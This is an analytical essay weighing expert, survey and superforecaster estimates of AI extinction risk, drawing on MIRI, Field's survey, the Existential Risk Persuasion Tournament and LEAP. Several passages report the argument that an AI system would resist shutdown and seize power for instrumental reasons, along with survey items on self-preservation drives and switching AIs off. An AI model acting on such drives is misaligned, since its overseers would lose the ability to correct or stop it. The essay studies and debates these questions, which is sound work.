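Safety researchers often cite instrumental convergence as an idea that other people miss. It is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main objectives are. For example, an AI system designing a drug cannot finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no fear of death. Someone new to the subject may assume that a system would resist being switched off only if a programmer had given it a survival instinct. Carlsmith applies the same idea to power, which he claims is useful for almost any objective.

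AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates how instrumental convergence can lead to conflict with an example of two agents, one that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but each agent has a reason to take control of whatever would help it get its way. This reasoning works best for an agent that always does whatever most advances a fixed objective. A system that pursued its goals less single-mindedly, or only until it had finished a task, might have little reason to seize anything. So a person can understand instrumental convergence well and still doubt that it applies to the systems companies will build.

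Researchers at Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think it does apply. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at human ability, and that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones, so building them would be lethally dangerous. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

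### What the specialists say

Many other safety researchers give high estimates. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares collect several more estimates in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They quote Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%; Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of doom at 70% and called estimates below about 20% very unreasonable; and Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic and accepted an interviewer's range of 10% to 90%.

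All three of those statements date from 2023. That year, Paul Christiano also estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in the same period. More than half of the risk he estimated was therefore of outcomes that most people would survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares collected these statements to support their own case, and everyone they quote signed the Center for AI Safety's declaration. Other specialists are far less pessimistic. Joseph Carlsmith's first estimate was about 5%, and Rohin Shah reached about 4% using the same six steps. Scott Alexander, a writer who has given out grants for AI safety, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most people in the field, including him, are "uncertain and confused". Because specialists disagree,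 a layperson who trusted only them would still have to choose among their views.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on who should be believed

Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask readers to defer to them. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they advise people to compare the arguments and to treat the question of why experts disagree as an afterthought. They think the disagreement is a sign that AI is still at a stage like alchemy, and that this immaturity is not reassuring in AI as it is in most fields. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built an atomic bomb, but AI developers can make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists growing larger and larger bombs while arguing about why they explode.

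They contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, where they think roughly 100 of 100 scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked global catastrophe. But that question is about the effects of a war, not its likelihood. The closest equivalent for AI is whether a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous, and some sceptics agree that it would. A computer scientist who reviewed the book in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025) had no doubt that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questioned whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

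The field's immaturity also counts against confident predictions of disaster. If nobody understands AI systems well, specialists who expect extinction may be as badly mistaken as engineers who don't. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement among experts does not prove their thesis.

Soares and Yudkowsky say in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* that MIRI pays their salaries from the donations of people who share their concern, that they do not expect to profit from the book, and that they would love to be wrong. MIRI began as a project to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky took a year to realise that this would not automatically go well, and a couple more to realise how hard it would be to make it go well. Soares once worked at Microsoft and Google, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, so he presumably has other ways to earn a living.

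Their main reply is that anyone can find a reason to dismiss any source: academics are out of touch, companies want publicity and charities want donations. People who reason this way end up with the opinion of whichever group they did not think to dismiss. That is a fair warning, but advice to judge the arguments instead is of limited use to Goldman's novice, who cannot check the premises. The advice also leaves open whether people who have studied the arguments for longer judge them better.

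### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to see whether their knowledge of safety research was related to their views on the danger. This survey was separate from Field's interviews with 25 researchers. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% responded. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

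Respondents first rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had based on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

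| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
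| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

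The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, so they probably come from only seven people. The last statement had the most support (78% in Field's abstract, 77% in the results). Respondents could agree with it without being very alarmed. Since 43% thought people overstated the risks, at least a fifth of respondents must have both agreed with the statement and thought the risks were overstated.

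Field identified two clusters of opinion by linking answers whose correlation was at least 0.25. In the "AI as controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that humans could switch them off and that the risks were overstated. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge also tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. People in the tool cluster generally wanted AGI sooner. An individual could hold some opinions from each cluster, and the averages near 3 suggest that many academics did.

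Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of safety research. The results show that 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, though Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. The alignment problem was familiar to more people, with 47% knowing it at least fairly well. Only 8% knew "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

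The people least familiar with these concepts were also the least concerned. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving system off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with it.

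### Knowledge and worry

That explanation is possible, but the correlation does not show that studying AI safety makes people more concerned, let alone that their concern is justified. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Friends or employers could also affect both what people read and what they fear.

The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks were overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The safety researchers' own answers probably explain part of the link. About 20 to 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% who trusted the off switch were three or four people. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, so none of them can have been among those three or four. If all seven knew the concept, leaving them out would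 raise the 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but with so few people, one or two different answers would change it a lot.

Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Just over half of respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew even a little about that term, so some people must have reached the idea without knowing its name. Someone who recognises "coherent extrapolated volition" has probably read Yudkowsky or his circle, but that reading may not have improved their judgement.

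Field also found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. A sceptic could attribute their worry to ignorance of machine learning just as easily as one could attribute other people's calm to ignorance of safety research.

Even if study does raise concern, whether that concern is justified depends on the quality of what people study. Years of reading astrology might strengthen someone's belief in horoscopes without improving their predictions. The survey included a small experiment on the effect of reading, in which respondents read a short passage chosen at random and rated the statements again. Their views did not change significantly, but this shows little about specialists, because a few minutes of reading is not comparable to years of study.

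### Selection into the field

Critics of the specialists say that people go into AI safety because they are already worried. This could produce a large gap in opinion even if the work taught them nothing. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If these people are ten times as likely as their colleagues to take up safety work, the share of safety researchers giving at least 10% would be

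(0.47 × 10) / (0.47 × 10 + 0.53 × 1) ≈ 90%

without anyone having changed their mind. The tenfold difference is only an assumption, but the same process probably raised the safety leaders' median of 25%.

Arguments that AI is dangerous often come with recruitment into the field. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* pairs a video about the danger with advice on finding a role in it. Personal contacts also recruit people. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?* recalls arriving in America for the first time in 2008 and staying with Anna Salamon, a stranger who urged the speaker to drop other work and take up AI risk. The most common response to the talk was that it helped people feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring. This suggests that the audience had been deferring a good deal, and as Goldman points out about followers, people who repeat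 a borrowed view add little evidence for it.

Selection continues after people join the field. Someone who studies the arguments for two years and decides the danger is small will probably find other work and no longer count as an AI safety specialist. Funding can add to the effect if worried donors prefer to support researchers who share their worry.

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, goes further and blames much of the alarm on effective altruism. He compares those who claim authority on this basis to Lenin's vanguard, a small group convinced that its special understanding of the future entitles it to direct everyone else. This is an argument against giving specialists political power, but their estimates could still be right.

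Defenders reply that every specialism selects for people who think its subject matters. Few people who think volcanoes are harmless become volcanologists, but people do not ignore evacuation orders for that reason. Selection alone therefore does not discredit a field, though homeopaths could make the same argument about themselves. Volcanologists differ from homeopaths in that their methods pass tests, many of which come from eruptions.

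There is some evidence that AI safety specialists' views reflect what they have learned. Yudkowsky turned from building superintelligence to warning about it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years before, so whatever drew him to the subject does not explain most of the later estimate. But specialists like to tell these stories, and an account of the field would also need to include the people who became less worried and left.

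Better evidence would come from asking people for their estimates before they enter the field and again several years later, including those who leave. Many fellowships reject more applicants than they accept, so researchers could compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. Both groups would have been similarly worried at the start, so any later gap would probably come from the fellowship. A programme could also pay sceptical computer scientists to study the subject for a year, with no reward for reaching either conclusion. If their estimates rose a lot, selection could not be the reason. Researchers would still have to compare their forecasts with events to find out whether the new estimates were more accurate.

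### Timothy Gowers reads his way in

The mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers began reading about extinction risk as an outsider in 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, invited him to join the advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He agreed with Tsimerman that mathematicians could help, and that lowering the probability of extinction by even 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

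He had put off the subject for years. Climate change worried him more, and he feared that reading about AI would give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it. He compares this with his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. Reluctance like his could help produce Field's correlation, because some people may stay unfamiliar with the arguments to avoid worrying.

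Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer consists of the arguments people think of when they first consider the subject. The next consists of the usual replies, followed by the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument that was answered long ago, and he came to think he had been doing much the same with AI.

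In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He mainly argued that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now puts those arguments in the bottom layer. *Computational Complexity* describes the rejoinder that Yudkowsky and Soares give in their book: AI may have no desires of its own, but people can still reason about it as though it did. For example, a chess program has no wish to win, but its opponent can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it does. A sceptic can answer that a chess program never tries to stop anyone from closing the window. The next layer would be about whether more general systems would behave differently, and the break-outs of 2026 are some evidence that they might.

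After a colleague gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Gowers finished it within 24 hours and found it better than reviews had led him to expect. He came to think less of his own reasons for dismissing the risk. He did not adopt the book's conclusion, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He wants readers who dismiss the risk because of initial objections to see that those objections have answers, which the readers would need to rebut.

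This is what we would expect to see if Gowers was learning, but Tsimerman drew him into the subject, and the colleague who gave him the book had also turned towards AI safety. The number of layers of objections and replies a person has read is also not a reliable guide to who is right, since people can build elaborate replies to defend a false theory. His experience is better evidence that many clever people dismiss the risk too quickly than that the risk is high.

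### Sergiu Klainerman remains sceptical

Sergiu Klainerman, another distinguished mathematician, followed the same events and remained unconvinced. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) calls fears of human extinction widely exaggerated and predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. Klainerman uses AI in his own research and accepts that it has produced impressive proofs.

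Klainerman mainly criticizes the idea of recursive self-improvement. Existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software or improve algorithms used in their training, but people set the objectives and decide how to measure success. He compares recursive self-improvement with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can reproduce many of the separate processes in a cell but cannot make them sustain one another. He expects a self-sustaining process of AI improvement to be even harder to create, because there is no example in nature to copy.

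Klainerman also doubts that optimisation can produce new concepts. Developers train a model to reduce a measure of error, and he asks what measure would have led anyone to discover calculus or evolution. He argues that AI's success with famous problems does not answer this, because mathematicians had already posed the problems and developed many of the methods. In his view, human thought also draws on bodily experience and on a reality beyond the physical world.

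The question about calculus is a good one, but the same reasoning might suggest that natural selection could never have produced the minds that discovered calculus, since it optimises only for survival and reproduction. Catastrophe also does not require AI to improve itself without human help. If people supplied the new ideas and AI did the rest of the work, superintelligence might still arrive, but later.

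Klainerman therefore mostly disputes the first of Carlsmith's steps, that people will soon be able to build such systems. He does not discuss instrumental convergence, and he says little about whether people could control a superintelligence if they built one. Gowers's old objection, by contrast, was about what a superintelligent system would want. Even if Klainerman is right about the limits of current AI, that would not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about what happens if those limits are overcome.

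The two sides are closer on policy than their estimates suggest. Klainerman wants companies to build powerful tools for science, medicine and industry and to stop trying to build machines that surpass people at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares also want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, because they think the attempt might succeed and that success would be catastrophic.

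## The view that forecasters with proven records should carry the most weight

Lab staff, social scientists and AI safety researchers all ask to be heard because of what they know. Superforecasters can point instead to hundreds of past predictions, mostly about politics and economics, on which they did better than nearly everyone else who tried. People who would defer to superforecasters think forecasting is a separate skill, and that someone can know a subject thoroughly and still be bad at predicting it.

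### Tetlock's experts and volunteers

Most of the evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. From the mid-1980s he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, then compared their forecasts with what happened. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming a trend would continue. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially in long-range forecasts about their own field.

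The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that a field has already settled, and that experts would have done much better on those. This is a fair defence of experts in general, but no field has settled whether AI will cause human extinction, so that question is more like the ones Tetlock asked.

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers later looked for people who could do better. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how the team recruited thousands of online volunteers, called the top 2% each year "superforecasters", and put them on teams together the following year. The forecasters answered questions such as who would win a foreign election or whether a country would see protests.

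IARPA used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Forecasters who overstate their confidence therefore get worse scores over many questions.

Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and adjust it often as news arrives. Suppose that 10% of national leaders lose office in a typical year, and that cabinet resignations are three times as likely in governments about to fall as in others. A resignation then triples the odds that the leader will fall, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. A specialist who knows the details of the leader's unpopularity might jump to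 80%.

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who works with Tetlock. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that in some domains ordinary people's forecasts were as accurate as experts', or maybe more accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

Karger and Tetlock run the Forecasting Research Institute with Josh Rosenberg. From June to October 2022, the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of various global disasters and tried to persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the hope was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce estimates both groups could accept.

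The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks to humanity generally. The institute advertised widely, and independent analysts chose the experts from hundreds of applicants based on their publications and work history. The experts were not a representative sample of any field. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

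Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed their forecasts, and revised them. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams, and members argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more.

The organisers asked 59 questions. Every participant had to answer those about extinction and catastrophe, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Karger says the organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did not ask about permanent disempowerment.

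Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that helped others forecast better. Karger thinks explanations matter because officials are reluctant to act on a number alone from strangers recruited online. The explanations and discussions totaled more than five million words.

### What the two groups answered

| Outcome | Superforecasters' median | Median of experts on that risk |
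|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| A natural event causes extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |

AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030, their estimate was 200 times as high. The ratio was smaller for catastrophe. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and put the nuclear risk at 4%.

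The experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about the technology than about its consequences. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined in the question by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, compared with 2% to 3% for superforecasters. According to Karger, the less worried participants expected regulation or other obstacles to slow AI down, were more hopeful about alignment, and thought people would decline to use systems that looked dangerous.

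The medians hide wide disagreement within each group. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Of the 29 AI experts who answered, two gave extremely low figures and the others ranged from roughly one in a thousand to near certainty. Some AI experts were therefore less worried than the typical superforecaster, and a person's group would have been a poor guide to their estimate.

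*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Even among the most active participants, few people changed their minds. Practical problems may be part of the reason. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the two groups met only after months of other work. One superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly across 59 questions. Others complained about teammates who made little effort, including some who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But better organisation might not have helped much, because the gap also stayed wide in a smaller follow-up with 22 participants, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's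 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk from AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but warns that they are not necessarily correct. The tournament stopped taking forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI predates almost everything that has made the public take AI seriously.

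A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much their answers should have changed in response to faster progress. The 78 superforecasters in the survey had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. (The second question covered extinction from any cause, so some of the increase may reflect other dangers.) Someone who trusts superforecasters and now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain should therefore use a figure nearer 1% than 0.38%. But on that assumption the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before, so different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the gap.

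### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year study. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out a plan for monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Superforecasters also take part. The institute can repeat a question to see whether opinions have changed. It first did this in 2026, with a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

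Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI. It used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe but gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates.

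| AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A person's overall estimate cannot be higher than their estimate for the scenario they consider most dangerous. If nearly all the experts considered rapid progress the most dangerous, their overall median for 2100 was at most 10%, below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The institute probably got a lower figure because it asked a different kind of expert, since its panel includes economists and the tournament's experts leaned towards effective altruism. Four years of rapid advances are unlikely to have reassured people. The lower median therefore gives some support to the charge that selection inflated the experts' figures in 2022.

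The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, so the superforecasters were not simply optimistic about AI. Some panellists expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a later one could kill a tenth of humanity. Whether that would happen depends on politics as much as technology.

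On another question, the exact wording determined whether an event counted. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models.

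### Reciprocal scoring

No such ruling will ever be possible for extinction. A forecaster promised payment in 2100 for accuracy, and interested only in the money, should say 0% whatever they believed, because they could collect it only if humanity survived. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

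The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers scored the predictions, which they could check as soon as everyone had answered. The idea is that if other people are trying hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict what they will say is to try hard to find it too.

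Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting other people's answers, so it also rewards an error that everyone shares. Suppose two people in separate rooms each estimate the number of sweets in the same jar and win a prize if their estimates match. Counting carefully is a good strategy for both, but if both have heard a rumour that the jar holds 500, each can win by saying 500 without counting. The method also leaves a participant's own probability unscored, so someone could predict other people's answers perfectly and be careless with their own.

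In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 3% for a catastrophe, compared with 12% for all AI experts. This is a reason to favour the low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future. Some evidence suggests they are for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

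Familiarity may also explain why superforecasters got better scores than experts. They were better only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters form a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what the others would say.

The expert panel adopted the same idea, but its answers were hard to interpret. It asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. A person who answers 25% for rapid progress may mean that it has a one-in-four chance of happening, or that they expect a quarter of the panel to choose it. The institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error in how it had presented the answers.

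### Which base rate to use

There is no data on how often superintelligence destroys its makers, so a forecaster who wants to start from a base rate has to take one from the many other kinds of events available. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice matters. If something has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above zero for things that have never happened. The figure of 100 technologies in the table is only for illustration.

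| Cases | Number | Extinctions | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since our species appeared | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Major technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Centuries in which people had the means to destroy themselves | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Other human species living when ours spread across the world | 4 | 4 | 83% |

Apart from the invented count of technologies, every row uses true facts about the past, yet the answers differ by a factor of about 2,500. A sceptic can class AI as one more technology, while Yudkowsky can class it as a more intelligent species. The first three rows are also weak evidence because nobody could have survived to record a human extinction.

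The tournament's results fit the suspicion that this choice causes much of the disagreement. Superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same answer on natural disasters, where evidence such as the record of large asteroid impacts covers millions of years and leaves little room for disagreement. Where no such record existed, the experts' figures were about seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger infers that the experts were not simply bad at handling small probabilities, since they would then have overestimated the risk of natural disasters too.

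In their written explanations, superforecasters cited several base rates, noting that earlier predictions of human-level AI had been wrong and that researchers' enthusiasm had often exceeded their results. They also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps 10,000 live in tribes with no outside contact, which is twice the number that would have to survive to avoid extinction. One team argued that an AI system would have no more reason to hunt down such people than we have to exterminate raccoons.

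The argument about remote tribes, like Marcus's objection to extinction scenarios, does little to show that disempowerment is unlikely. The superforecasters' 0.38% was for extinction alone, so it should not be compared with the AI Impacts survey's 5%, which covered both extinction and disempowerment.

Forecasters reply that when the right base rate is uncertain, they should weigh several, as they normally do. The alternative is to reason from a theory of how superintelligent systems will behave, and the experts Tetlock studied did badly when they relied on a single theory. But choosing the weights also takes judgement, and nobody has scored superforecasters on how well they choose them for an event like this.

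### From months to decades

Superforecasters earned their name mostly on questions that closed within about a year. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance on questions about five years ahead, and 2100 was 78 years away when the tournament took place. Karger also points out that most of what is known about good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lay between 20% and 80%. The ability to tell 60% from 70% may not extend to much smaller probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in thirty.

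Checking that ability would take a very large number of questions. If one forecaster gave a 0.38% chance and another a 3% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happened, that outcome would have had a 68% chance if the first forecaster was right and about a 5% chance if the second was. It would therefore be strong evidence for the first. But human extinction is a single event. If humanity survives to 2100, the odds in favour of the superforecasters' median over the experts' will improve by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, which is almost no evidence about who was right.

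Forecasters could answer by showing that people who do well on short-range questions agree about long-range ones. So far they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute scored answers to 38 early questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and found no correlation between accuracy and estimates of existential risk. Not all forecasters with strong records give low estimates, either. Samotsvety, a group known for winning forecasting competitions, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Takeover is a broader outcome than extinction, but that difference would have to explain a more than sixtyfold gap between this estimate and the low estimates of extinction.

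The best argument for superforecasters is therefore that nobody else has a record of predicting events decades away either, and that AI experts' familiarity with the technology does not make them good at estimating probabilities. The experts may also have been influenced by the organisers' reading material on AI risk, which listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' eventual median was 3%. Superforecasters saw the same list and gave much lower estimates, perhaps because they are harder to sway or perhaps because they took less notice of people who knew more. Part of the question also concerns subjects they know well, since an AI system that tried to wipe out humanity would have to defeat several governments with armies and nuclear weapons.

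Karger says that both groups may be wrong, but that their numbers are a useful starting point because they let people see where they differ. Central banks have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation for decades for much the same purpose. He also points out that politicians who debate AI risks already rely on forecasts, even if they never put a number on them. A minister who decides that the danger is too remote to justify a law has made an estimate, and nobody can check how they arrived at it.

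## The view that no estimate is reliable enough to guide policy

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both say that any probability of catastrophe is a guess. According to Scribner, Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". Some critics think governments should take that remark literally. They think no group, including superforecasters, has the evidence to justify a number to the people who would live under the resulting laws, so they would not replace one group's number with another's.

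### Frequencies, theories and hunches

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a reliable theory or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. Using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried comparing it to the extinction of other species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these cases whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

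A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on inventions nobody has made and on how governments behave, and no tested theory covers either. Joseph Carlsmith calculates the risk from the probabilities of six steps, but he had to supply each probability using his own judgement.

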